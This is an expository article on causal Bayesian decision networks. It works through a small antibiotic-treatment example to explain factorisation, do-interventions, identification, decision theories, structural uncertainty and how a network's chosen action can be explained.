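# Causal Bayesian decision networks and whether their actions can be made interpretable

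## The basic concepts of causal decision networks

A causal Bayesian decision network is a diagram of causes and effects that a computer or a person can use to choose an action when some of the facts are uncertain. Arrows run from causes to effects, and probabilities give the strength of each influence. The diagram also includes the available actions and a score for each possible outcome. Given some evidence, the system revises its probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected utility, or average score. The same object is called a causal influence diagram in much of the literature.

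Causal decision networks have been built for medicine. Leibovici, Fishman and colleagues, in *A Causal Probabilistic Network for Optimal Treatment of Bacterial Infections*, built one because about a third of physicians' antibiotic prescriptions for such infections are inappropriate, while appropriate treatment halves a death rate of about 30%. A later system, TREAT, was tested in a randomised trial with 2,326 patients. According to a 2025 review, *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, TREAT recommended an appropriate antibiotic for 70% of patients, and the physicians prescribed one for 57%. On the wards that had the system, 73% of patients got appropriate treatment, against 64% on the control wards. The ward comparison matters more because it measures the treatment patients received. Still, few networks of this kind are in everyday clinical use,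 partly because their adoption depends on clinicians wanting them.

### A small antibiotic problem

TREAT can distinguish 22 pathogens or groups of pathogens, but a network with five nodes is enough to show the parts of a causal decision network. In this example, an ill patient may have a bacterial infection. Nobody can see the infection directly, but there is a quick test, which is sometimes wrong. The system has to decide whether to give an antibiotic.

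| Node | What it stands for | Type | Parents | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | The patient has the infection | Chance | None | P(B=1) = 0.3 |
| T | The test is positive | Chance | B | 0.8 if B=1; 0.1 if B=0 |
| A | The patient gets the antibiotic | Decision | T | The system chooses |
| R | The patient recovers | Chance | B, A | If B=1: 0.9 with the drug, 0.4 without. If B=0: 0.8 either way |
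| U | The score | Utility | R, A | 100 for recovery, minus 10 for the drug |

A value of 1 means yes and 0 means no. The 0.8 in the row for R means that an uninfected patient recovers less often than an infected one on the drug. This would make sense if the uninfected patient had another illness that the antibiotic doesn't affect.

### Graph, tables and factorisation

The drawing behind the table is a directed acyclic graph. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines between them, called edges. "Directed" means that every edge is an arrow, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. B and A have arrows into R, so they are R's parents and R is their child. A node's descendants are all the nodes that can be reached from it by following the arrows.

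Despite the ban on cycles, these networks can represent feedback, which is common. Prices, for example, affect the quantities that people sell, and quantities affect prices. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, models this case with a separate price node and quantity node for each period. He also points out that any joint probability distribution has some representation without a cycle.

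Each chance node has a conditional probability table, which lists the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. R has two parents with two values each, so its table needs four entries (two of them happen to be 0.8). B has no parents and needs one number. Multiplying the right entries together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

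This product is the factorisation of the joint distribution. For B and T alone, it covers four cases. The patient is infected and tests positive with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and is infected but tests negative with probability 0.06. The patient is uninfected but tests positive with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and is uninfected and tests negative with the remaining probability of 0.63.

The formula is simplified mostly by the arrows that are missing from the network. There is no arrow from T to R, so the network's builder has assumed that, given infection and treatment, the test result gives no further information about recovery. Assumptions like this keep the tables small. Twenty yes/no variables with no structure need over a million probabilities, but 160 are enough if no variable has more than three parents. Shachter stresses that a missing arrow is a stronger claim than a present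 one, which permits a dependence without requiring it.

### Seeing and setting

The network so far represents only probabilities, not causes. We could reverse the arrow between infection and test, so that T is the parent of B. The test would then be positive with probability 0.31, and the patient would be infected with probability 0.24/0.31 (about 0.77) after a positive test and 0.06/0.69 (about 0.09) after a negative one. Multiplying these probabilities gives the same joint probabilities as before, so no amount of observational data on B and T could favour one network over the other.

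The two networks disagree once someone intervenes. Suppose a prankster paints a positive line onto the test strip. In the original network, the patient's chance of infection stays at 0.3. In the reversed one, it rises to 0.77, because that network treats the test result as a cause of infection. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl 2013, originally from 1994) makes the same point with a barometer, where a low reading is evidence of an incoming storm unless someone has pushed the needle down. More generally, the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a factorisation can pass tests against data and still fail to hold when someone takes control of a variable.

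Pearl's notation for taking control is do. The expression do(a) means setting the action to a from outside, as opposed to observing that a was taken. What makes a network causal is a rule for what happens to the product under do:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xᵢ = x)) = ∏ P(xⱼ | parents of xⱼ), over every j except i, if xᵢ = x, and 0 otherwise

This is the truncated factorisation, the same product with one factor removed. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (2024) describes the same operation as surgery on the network, which deletes every arrow into the variable and replaces its table with one that gives the chosen value probability 1. The causal assumption is that all the other tables stay as they were. This is a substantial assumption, because it means each table describes a separate mechanism in the world that keeps working when somebody overrules one of the others.

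Suppose a hospital's doctors give the antibiotic to everyone who tests positive and to nobody else. Its records show that about 88% of treated patients and about 77% of untreated patients recover, a gap of 11 percentage points. If the doctors instead ignored the test and treated everyone, the probability of recovery would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83. If they treated no one, it would be 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.68. The true average effect is therefore 15 points, and the records understate it because the treated patients were mostly infected. Pearl shows that this kind of distortion disappears once the parents of the action, in this case the test result, are held fixed. Among patients with the same test result, the prediction is the same whether the treatment is observed or set by intervention.

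Real actions rarely set one variable and affect others only through it, as do(a) does. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (Heckerman, 2013) gives the example of making a car battery fail. Pouring out the battery fluid counts as setting the battery to "bad" because any further effects occur through the battery, but blowing up the car does not count because it also empties the fuel tank. The same problem would arise for A if the drug came with a week of bed rest.

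### Decisions and scores

Two more types of node turn a causal network into a decision network. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes this as splitting the nodes of a Bayesian network into chance, decision and utility nodes. A chance node, usually drawn as an oval, is an uncertain quantity. A decision node, usually a square, is a choice the system makes. It has no probability table until the system has a rule for choosing. A utility node, often a diamond, is a score for outcomes that the values of its parents completely determine.

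Unlike other arrows, those into a decision node are information edges, which show what information is available at the time of the decision. The arrow from T to A means that the test result is known before the decision about the drug. There is no arrow from B to A because the decision-maker cannot directly observe whether the patient is infected.

The scores in the example are 100 for recovery without the drug, 90 for recovery with it, 0 for no recovery without it and −10 for no recovery with it. These scores assume that the value of recovery and the penalty for taking the drug can simply be added. In *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, Vassend (2026) observes that people who draw influence diagrams often add scores this way for convenience, and he argues that causal knowledge should decide when this is allowed. Someone might reasonably judge the value of drinking orange juice separately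 from the value of taking a medicine, until they learn that the two together cause a nasty side effect. Vassend's antibiotic example includes a node for adverse reactions. The network above has no such node, so its fixed penalty of 10 has to represent everything that is bad about taking the drug.

### Where these networks came from

The decision part of the network, the influence diagram, came first. *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective* traces the earliest use of influence diagrams to 1973, in a model of political conflicts in the Persian Gulf that was meant to measure the value of information gathered by the US Defense Intelligence Agency. The usual tool, a decision tree, would have needed far too many branches because it gives every possible course of events its own. The analysts first used influence diagrams to get smaller trees, then found that the diagrams also helped them talk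 to experts and policy makers.

Ronald Howard and James Matheson described these networks, which they called influence diagrams, in a 1981 technical report. Horvitz (2005), in *From the Guest Editor*, recounts that interested readers had to hunt for copies until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it 24 years later. This early report, published as *Influence Diagrams* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), already presents the diagram as a formal description for computers that is also "easily understood by people in all walks of life".

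Pearl's Bayesian networks, which have only chance nodes, reached computer science in the 1980s and soon overtook influence diagrams there. In a 2005 note, *Influence Diagrams: Historical and Personal Perspectives*, Pearl says this happened because Howard and Matheson's original diagrams lacked a formal basis for features such as reading off independencies and computing efficiently, whereas Bayesian networks had these features by definition.

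Decision analysts, meanwhile, avoided the word "cause". Shachter and Heckerman (2016), in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, recall that it was "taboo" in their field, even though choosing an action is a matter of deciding what to change in the world. The same two researchers had joined the traditions in 1994. Heckerman and Shachter (2013), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, the online reissue of that paper, show what an ordinary influence diagram can miss. Somebody bets heads or tails on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whichever way the bet goes, so a diagram that records only probabilities needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet on any particular toss, switching the bet switches the result. Their causal influence diagram rules out the omission. It requires that once a node's parents have their values, no decision can make any further difference to the node.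 (A follow-up paper, Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, adds that causal claims may vary with the decisions available.)

### Hidden variables and names

The infection B is a latent variable, meaning that it is in the model but nobody observes it directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable as observable at a particular decision if it is a parent of the decision node, and latent otherwise. By this definition, recovery is also latent when the system chooses, because it has not happened yet.

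A latent, or hidden, variable is uninterpretable only when nobody can say what in the world it stands for. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose existence and position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846, the planet was a latent variable in their model of the solar system, but they knew what the variable stood for. The same is true of infection. Data can also be fully observed and still uninterpretable, as when a drone's operator receives every point of its LiDAR feed (distance measurements made with laser light) but cannot make anything of them.

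A node's semantic label, the name or description of what it stands for, connects the node to the world. Edges can have labels too, such as "the drug kills the bacteria" on the arrow from A to R. A label can still be very ambiguous. Heckerman and Shachter criticise one of their own, "cardiovascular status", because it might refer to a patient's average blood pressure over a week or to the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain.

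### What "interpretable" can mean

People who call these networks interpretable or explainable often mean several things at once. The sepsis review praises Bayesian networks because a clinician can track the chain of events behind a prediction. It also says clinicians should understand the basis of a recommendation and be free to reject or modify it. *Predicting the causative pathogen among children with pneumonia* says causal Bayesian networks give explainable results because they offer a clear map of the variables and combine data with expert knowledge. These descriptions mix three separate questions, and a network can do well on one and badly on another.

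Anyone can follow the calculation for the antibiotic network with pencil and paper. A network with ten thousand nodes would require the same kind of arithmetic, but no doctor would get through it during a ward round.

Suppose a learning program had added B by itself and called it H1. The doctor could still check every multiplication but, without knowing what H1 stood for, would have no idea what had a probability of 0.3.

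A decision is contestable if someone can challenge it by pointing to a specific error, and the challenge can change the decision. For example, a doctor who knows that a virus is going round may object that 0.3 is too high for this week's patients. The doctor has then identified a particular number and given a reason to change it. Rejecting the recommendation is easier, but it leaves the 0.3 in the table for the next patient, even though this one goes without the drug.

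## How the network chooses an action

Written as a formula, the action a* with the highest expected utility is:

a* = argmax over a of Σₒ P(o | do(a), e) × U(o, a)

Here e is the evidence, o ranges over the possible outcomes, and U(o, a) is the score for outcome o after action a. The sum is the average score of action a, and "argmax" means the action with the largest average. In the antibiotic example, the evidence is the test result, the outcome is whether the patient recovers, and the action is giving or withholding the drug.

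Other rules are possible, such as taking the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The usual argument for using the average is that anyone with logically consistent preferences must choose as if maximising an expected utility. Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante (2018), in *A Guiding Principle for Causal Decision Problems*, start from this argument and add the do operator. In their version an outcome is either good or bad, so the best action is the one with the highest probability of a good outcome under do(a). The antibiotic problem is slightly harder because the drug itself subtracts 10 points.

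### From a test result to a decision

The utility node supplies U(o, a), but P(o | do(a), e) takes some work. It comes from the truncated factorisation, which drops the factor for the action:

P(b, t, r | do(a)) = P(b) × P(t | b) × P(r | b, a)

The system knows the test result t but not the infection b. Dividing by P(t) and adding up over both values of b gives:

P(r | do(a), t) = Σ_b P(b | t) × P(r | b, a)

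The first factor on the right is the posterior probability of infection, and the second comes directly from the table for R. For a patient with a negative test, the full calculation has six steps.

1. Enter the evidence. A negative test leaves two possible cases: infected with a negative test (probability 0.06) and uninfected with a negative test (0.63).
2. Update the posterior. P(B=1 | T=0) is 0.06/0.69, or about 0.087.
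3. Cut the edges into the action. The system is about to set A itself, so the habits of whoever usually prescribes the drug no longer matter. The test result still counts, because step 2 has already used it.
4. Predict the outcome of each action. The patient recovers with probability 0.087 × 0.9 + 0.913 × 0.8 = 0.809 on the drug, and 0.087 × 0.4 + 0.913 × 0.8 = 0.765 without it.
5. Score each action. The drug gets 80.9 − 10 = 70.9 and no drug gets 76.5.
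6. Compare the scores. The system withholds the drug.

The same steps give these results for other patients:

| Patient | P(B=1) | Recovery with drug | Recovery without | Score with drug | Score without | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative test | 0.087 | 80.9% | 76.5% | 70.9 | 76.5 | Withhold |
| No test | 0.3 | 83% | 68% | 73 | 68 | Treat |
| Positive test | 0.774 | 87.7% | 49.0% | 77.7 | 49.0 | Treat |

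Even after a negative test, the drug would raise the patient's chance of recovery by about 4 percentage points. The system withholds the drug because that gain is worth less than the 10-point penalty.

In all three cases, the system gives the drug if the probability of infection, p = P(B=1), exceeds 0.2. The drug scores 70 + 10p and no drug scores 80 − 40p, and these are equal when p is 0.2. This threshold is the drug's penalty (10) divided by the value of the extra recovery it brings to an infected patient (50). Someone who thought the penalty should be 20 would have a threshold of 0.4 and would stop treating untested patients.

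The steps work in this order only because the drug cannot affect a test done before it was given. A temperature reading taken the next day would be different, because what a fever indicates depends on whether the patient was treated. In general, P(o | do(a), e) means intervening first and then conditioning on the evidence.

The action with the best average outcome can be bad for a particular patient. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) gives a toy model in which 90% of people are in good health if they take a drug, and only 10% would be in good health without it. The drug harms the 10% who would be healthy without it. Giving the drug is still the right decision unless some evidence shows who those people are.

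### Seeing the drug and giving the drug

The formula contains do(a) because the records a system learns from may come from people who knew more than it does. Suppose the antibiotic system learns from the records of a hospital whose doctors could tell from experience who was infected. They treated 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others. The causal graph for these records has an arrow from B to A, which the graph for the system's own decision lacks.

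For an untested patient, a naive system looks up how patients with and without the drug fared in the records. Among the treated patients, 79% had the infection (0.27/0.34), and among the untreated, only 5% did (0.03/0.66). With these probabilities, the scores are 77.9 with the drug and 78.2 without it, so the naive system does not give the drug. Using the do-operator instead gives scores of 73 with the drug and 68 without it, so the patient gets the drug.

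The naive system wrongly changes its estimate of the patient's chance of infection depending on which action it is evaluating. It uses 79% for giving the drug and 5% for withholding it, but the patient's actual chance is 30% in both cases. Leaving patients untreated looks good in the records because the doctors left mostly healthy people untreated.

The error can be much larger. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic that gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. None of the oldest patients recover on either treatment. With one choice of the model's free parameter, the recovery rate in the records is 0% for treatment 0 and 37.5% for treatment 1. But if the clinic gave everyone the same treatment, 40% would recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. An agent that doesn't see the patients' ages would pick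 treatment 1, the worse treatment, with great confidence.

Conditioning on a recorded action is still safe when the evidence includes every parent of the action. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, argue that an agent learning from its own trial and error meets this condition, because it has access to whatever its choices were based on. An agent learning from somebody else's behaviour may lack some of that information. In one of their examples, a self-driving car learns from human drivers who brake when they see the tail light of the car ahead, but its data contain only the positions and speeds of other cars. Learning Go from masters' games is safer, since the learner can see everything on the board that the masters could see.

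### When records are enough

An effect is identified if the available data and assumptions allow only one value for it. A hidden common cause of the action and the outcome, such as infection in the hospital's records, can prevent identification.

The standard test is the back-door criterion. A back-door path is a route between the action and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the action. The hospital's records have one, A ← B → R. A set of observed variables Z meets the criterion if it blocks every back-door path and contains no descendants of the action. The effect then follows from the adjustment formula:

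P(r | do(a)) = Σ_z P(r | a, z) × P(z)

Suppose laboratory cultures later showed which patients had been infected, and the hospital kept the results. Then B can serve as Z. Among treated patients, 90% of the infected and 80% of the uninfected recovered, and weighting these rates by 0.3 and 0.7 gives the correct 83%. The naive calculation used the same recovery rates but weighted them by 0.79 and 0.21, the shares of infected and uninfected patients among the treated.

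If the hospital recorded only treatment and recovery, the drug's effect would not be identified. A second hospital, where no hidden cause is at work, could have identical records after giving the drug to a random 34% of its patients. In both hospitals' records, 87.9% of treated patients recover, against 78.2% of untreated ones. At the second hospital, the drug adds 9.8 points of recovery, just less than its penalty, so withholding it is correct. At the first, it adds 15 points, so treating is correct. More records of the same kind would not show which hospital they came from.

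Adjusting instead for the test result, which is easier to record than the infection, barely helps. The estimated effect goes from 9.8 to 9.9 points, when the true effect is 15. The doctors in this hospital acted on the infection, so even among patients with the same test result, the treated ones were far more likely to be infected. Adjusting for the test would have worked if the doctors had decided based on the test alone.

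The test is more useful if its error rates are known. In the hospital, 29.9% of patients got the drug and recovered, and 20% got the drug, recovered and had tested positive. Let x be the share who got the drug, recovered and were infected. The test detects 80% of infections and gives a false positive for 10% of the uninfected, so 0.8x + 0.1(0.299 − x) = 0.2, and x is 0.243. Repeating this for every combination of treatment and recovery shows how infection is distributed across the records, which makes it possible to calculate the drug's true effect. The calculation assumes that, among patients with the same infection status, the test result is unrelated to treatment and recovery. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes a related approach that uses two proxies for the hidden cause.

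The front-door criterion, which *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) extends, is another way to deal with a hidden common cause. It uses a variable that lies between the action and the outcome. The level of the drug in the blood might serve as this variable, if the drug affects recovery only through this level and infection doesn't alter how much of the drug patients absorb. The drug's effect on the blood level and the blood level's effect on recovery can then be estimated from records and combined to give the drug's effect on recovery.

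Pearl's do-calculus is a general method with three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. According to *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), these rules will turn a causal expression into a purely observational one whenever this is possible. *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018) adds that an algorithm by Shpitser and Pearl produces a formula if and only if the effect is identified. If the algorithm finds no formula, someone has to collect different data, run an experiment or make a further assumption. These methods assume that the graph is correct. If it wrongly omits the arrow from B to A, the algorithm will return an incorrect formula.

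### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have long disputed whether an agent should use the do-operator to choose its actions. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, while causal decision theory recommends the one with the best effects. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) write the expected utilities that the two theories maximise as E[U | A=a, e] and E[U | do(a), e], respectively. Causal theory cuts the graph's arrows into the action, while evidential theory leaves them in place, so information can flow backwards along them.

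*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) illustrates the difference with a parasite that harms people and might also make them fond of cats. Loving cats is a small, harmless pleasure, but it is a sign of having the parasite. An evidential agent may therefore avoid cats, although this does nothing to remove the parasite, while a causal agent enjoys them. The naive system that refused the antibiotic made the same mistake as the evidential agent.

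Evidential theory looks better in Newcomb's problem, where an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the second one. Causal agents take both boxes because the contents are already fixed, and they almost never get the million, while evidential agents take only the closed box and almost always get it. MacDermott and colleagues also describe functional decision theory, which applies the do-operator to the agent's decision rule instead of its single action. It also takes only the closed box.

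The dispute matters less for a medical network. If the network chooses a treatment based only on the test result, and learns from patients it treated that way, then the evidence includes every parent of its action, so it would make the same choice under either theory.

### Uncertain tables and graphs

So far we have assumed that the system's tables and graph are known, but in practice both are partly guesses. The Bayesian approach is to treat them as unknowns and average over their posterior.

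Suppose the true infection rate is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. For an untested patient, the scores are 71 with the drug and 76 without it if the rate is 10%, and 75 and 60 if it is 50%. The averages are 73 and 68, so the system gives the drug. These averages match the earlier scores because the scores are linear in the infection rate, and the average rate is still 30%. The uncertainty would matter more if the system could find out the rate before acting.

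For graphs, Dhir, Diaconu and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning*, give the general formula. With G for the graph, θ for the tables (or, more generally, the mechanisms) and D for the past data, and leaving out the current patient's evidence to keep it short, it is:

P(o | do(a), D) = Σ_G P(G | D) × ∫ P(o | do(a), θ, G) × P(θ | G, D) dθ

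Each graph makes its own prediction about the action, and the prediction counts in proportion to the graph's probability.

The winning action may be one that is best under none of the graphs. Imagine a patient with both an infection and an inflammation. In one graph, the infection causes the inflammation. In the other, the inflammation allows the infection to take hold. Doctors find the two graphs equally likely, and there are three possible treatments:

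| Treatment | Score if infection comes first | Score if inflammation comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Anti-inflammatory | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| A weaker dose of both | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A system that picked one graph and acted on it would never choose the weaker dose of both, even though that action has the highest expected score.

Analysts nevertheless normally pick one graph, according to Kaptein (2025) in *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making*. His example is a job training programme whose participants are more likely to find work. The training may help them, or people with better prospects may be more likely to sign up. If the first explanation has a probability of 60%, an analyst who picks the likeliest graph treats the training as certain to work. Suppose expanding the programme costs 70 and brings benefits of 100 if the training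 works and nothing otherwise. The analyst expects a gain of 30, but averaging over both graphs gives an expected loss of 10.

Kaptein proves that averaging minimises the expected loss if the true graph is among the candidates and the prior probabilities are right. He finds that averaging matters most when the graphs are about equally probable, when they call for very different actions, and when the wrong action leads to a large loss.

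The network should average the scores, not the actions. Kaptein sometimes blurs this distinction by describing the method as weighting each graph's best policy by the graph's probability. The two methods choose the same action under the squared losses in his simulations, but not in general, and his main example of averaging going wrong depends on the difference. In that example, two graphs imply opposite effects, any sufficiently large action avoids a heavy loss, and averaging supposedly leads to an action near zero, which incurs the loss under both graphs. Averaging the actions could lead there, but averaging the losses could not, because an action near zero has the highest average loss.

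A more serious problem is obtaining the graphs' probabilities, since observational data alone cannot determine the direction of an arrow between two variables. Kaptein avoids this problem in his simulations by assuming particular kinds of curved relationships or uneven noise, but he says that no method currently works well when the possible cause is a yes/no variable. Every chance node in the antibiotic network is a yes/no variable, so the probabilities of its possible graphs would have to come mostly from medical knowledge or experiments.

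There are also too many graphs to list. Five variables can form 29,281 different directed acyclic graphs, and ten can form about 4 × 10¹⁸. Dhir and colleagues avoid listing them by training a neural network on artificial datasets with known causes, so that it can produce the averaged prediction directly from a new dataset. It outperformed the Bayesian methods they compared it with, and matched the exact answer where they could calculate one. But because the network does not produce the individual graphs, a doctor could not look up which of them drove the prediction. The method also assumes that there are no hidden common causes, so it does not address the problem in the hospital's records. Beretta warns that this assumption often makes models unrealistic.

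An agent that can experiment has less need to average. Park and Lee consider an agent that knows only a class of graphs that fit the data equally well. Their algorithm keeps the sets of variables that could be the best intervention targets in at least one of the graphs, and the agent learns by trying them. A similar filter would discard the weaker dose of both drugs. Discarding it makes sense for an agent that will eventually learn which graph is right, but not for a doctor who has only one chance to treat a patient.

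Experiments don't remove the dependence on the graph either. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (Huang, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods that use a causal graph to choose interventions with one that ignores causes. No method was best on all thirteen datasets, and the one that ignores causes remained competitive in several cases. A wrong graph or an omitted variable could change the rankings substantially.

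### Sequences of decisions

Most real problems involve several decisions, and an early one may determine what information is available for later ones. In the antibiotic example, the first decision is whether to run the test. The solution is to work backwards from the last decision. After a positive result (probability 0.31) the best action scores 77.7, and after a negative one (0.69) it scores 76.5, so a tested patient can expect 76.9, compared with 73 for an untested patient. The test is therefore worth running if doing so lowers the score by less than 3.9 points.

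Shachter and Heckerman use the term "value of clairvoyance" for the most that someone should pay to observe a variable before making a decision. For infection, this value is 7 points, because a system that knew B could expect a score of 80. The imperfect test provides a little over half of those 7 points.

Working backwards requires finding the best action at each decision for every possible history of observations and earlier actions. The number of histories grows quickly with the number of decisions. If a hospital tests a patient every morning for ten days and decides after each test whether to give the drug that day, the last decision depends on ten test results, each positive or negative, and nine earlier treatment decisions, which makes 524,288 possible histories.

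No-forgetting is the assumption that each decision takes all earlier observations and decisions into account. Limited-memory influence diagrams drop this assumption. Khaled and Hansen (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, explain that dropping it lets the modeller trade the quality of a strategy against the difficulty of finding it. Dropping it also suits teams whose members can't share everything they know. If the hospital looked only at the latest test result, it would need two entries per day, one for a positive result and one for a negative.

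But forgetting makes the decisions harder to solve separately. The best rule for Tuesday depends on what Monday's rule was likely to do, and Monday's best rule depends on Tuesday's. With four possible rules per day, the ten days allow 1,048,576 combinations. In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, de Campos and Zaffalon (2011) proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a simple structure and few values per variable, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For such networks, an efficient method can get as close to the best score as the user wants. Their exact algorithm solved random problems with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ possible strategies. More recent work, such as *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics* (2023), translates the diagram into a form that general-purpose optimisation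 software can handle.

### The cost of a single prediction

Even one prediction can require a lot of computation, because a node's probability table grows exponentially with its number of parents. A node whose nine parents each have six values needs probabilities for about ten million combinations. *From inference to influence* (Vonk, 2026) reduces the computation by translating the network into a binary decision diagram, a compressed structure that stores repeated parts once. The translation can be slow, but the system does it only once and each later query is fast, which is useful when comparing thousands of possible interventions. On a network about job training and income, the method was more than ten times as fast as two standard exact methods once the variables had enough values. Part of this gap may be due to programming languages, as Vonk's method ran in C and C++ and the others in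 Python.

Vonk also used the method to search for the best intervention in a network about climate and conflict in southeastern Iraq. The intervention it found lowers the expected number of conflict deaths from 34.6 to 4.9 by nearly tripling rice production, reducing population density by almost three quarters and increasing rainfall by about a quarter. People cannot increase rainfall, and Vonk suggests water management and development projects as indirect substitutes. The formula for a* can return an impossible action like this unless the modeller restricts the list to actions that people can take. The result also depends on a causal graph that Vonk describes as preliminary.

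### A robot that stacks blocks

*A Causal Bayesian Network and Probabilistic Programming Based Reasoning Framework* (Cannizzaro, Groom and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete system of this kind, built for a robot that stacks blocks. The robot must add a block to a tower without toppling it. Its camera shows only roughly where the blocks are, and its arm doesn't place them exactly where intended. The true state of the tower is therefore a latent variable, like the infection, and the camera image is evidence about it, like the test result.

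The robot considers 25 positions on top of the tower. For each one, it simulates the physics 50 times with different errors in the camera and the arm, and estimates the probability that the tower stands given do(position) and the camera image. The score is effectively 1 if the tower stands and 0 if it falls. The robot plans only one block ahead, which takes less computation than planning a sequence of blocks.

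It also departs slightly from the argmax, the position with the highest probability, by taking the centre of all positions that have a probability of at least 0.8 and are within 0.2 of the best. This is sensible because, with 50 simulations per position, small differences at the top can easily be noise, and the centre of the safe region is far from its edges.

In simulated tests, the model correctly predicted whether a tower would stand 88.6% of the time. The robot then placed a block successfully in 471 of 500 attempts (94.2%), while a simple rule that always aimed for the centre of the top block succeeded in 372 (74.4%). When the arm made no errors, the robot succeeded in all 50 attempts and the simple rule in 35. The researchers also ran the system on a real robot without retuning it, but gave no success rate.

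These results are good evidence for simulating physics and errors before acting, but they provide little evidence about the value of the do-operator. The robot chooses the position itself and nothing hidden influences both its choice and the tower, so conditioning on the position would have given the same probabilities. The simple rule also didn't account for physics or the lower blocks. A fairer test of causal reasoning would train the robot on records from a human builder who could see the tower better than the robot's camera can.

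Newer robot projects have moved from handling blocks to interacting with people and recovering from failed plans. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) uses a causal network to find behaviour that would make a robot seem more competent to the person following it. The researchers had too few real interactions to discover the causes reliably, and they note that a domain expert typically specifies the graph in such cases. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) trains a similar network in simulation and adapts it on a real robot. In *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026), the robot tests a plan before carrying it out, and if the plan fails the test, the system diagnoses the reason instead of trying another plan at random.

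*Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios* (2026) is the project closest to the hospital example. It estimates how much a robot's signal to people in a corridor changes the robot's chance of completing its task, and compares naive and causally adjusted estimates from the same data.

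## Explaining a chosen action from the network

A doctor who asks why the system withheld the antibiotic wants to know why it ranked withholding the drug above giving it. The system chose the action with the higher score, so an explanation has to cover both scores. We assume here that every node represents what its label describes. Under that assumption, the network contains everything the explanation needs.

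According to *Information Structures for Causally Explainable Decisions* (Cox, 2021), research on explainable AI mainly deals with explaining observations and predictions, such as why a patient has a fever or what will probably happen next. Explaining a decision also requires describing the available actions, their effects on the outcome and the preferences between outcomes.

### Subtracting one score from the other

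In the antibiotic example, the difference between the two scores is:

EU(drug) − EU(no drug) = 50 × P(B=1) − 10

The 50 and the 10 also set the threshold of 0.2. The two 0.8s for uninfected patients cancel out. The drug would be worth 50 points if the patient were infected, but after a negative test the probability of infection, P(B=1), is only 0.087. The drug's expected benefit is therefore 4.3 points, about 5.7 less than its penalty of 10.

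This explanation is contrastive: it explains why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) surveyed research on how people explain things to each other and concluded that machine explanations should be contrastive too. They also recommend ruling out every alternative, using simple components and leaving out whatever is irrelevant. Subtraction helps remove irrelevant factors because anything that affects both actions equally cancels out. If the hospital had a third option, such as a weaker antibiotic, the doctor would need a second subtraction, and the weaker drug might be worse for a different reason.

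### Why the most probable state is a poor explanation

The patient's most probable condition does not always explain the chosen action. An untested patient has a 0.7 probability of having no infection, yet the system gives the drug. A doctor told only that the patient was probably uninfected would expect the system to withhold it.

Giving the drug scores 5 points higher than withholding it, since 50 × 0.3 − 10 = 5. Treating an uninfected patient loses 10 points, while failing to treat an infected one loses 40, so the drug is worth giving even when infection is fairly unlikely.

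Many explanation methods nevertheless search for the most probable combination of values for the unobserved variables. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) calls this the explanation of evidence, or abduction. For an untested, untreated patient, the most probable combination is "uninfected, and would test negative", with a probability of 0.63. That is a reasonable summary of the patient's condition, but it leaves out how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

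*Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations* (Fan and Toni, 2022) instead explains a choice by the goals it meets. In the paper's example, a financial adviser recommends bonds because they meet the client's goals of stability and low risk. A client who wants to see the reasoning can read it as a dispute in which an imaginary opponent questions whether bonds meet the two goals and a proponent shows that they do.

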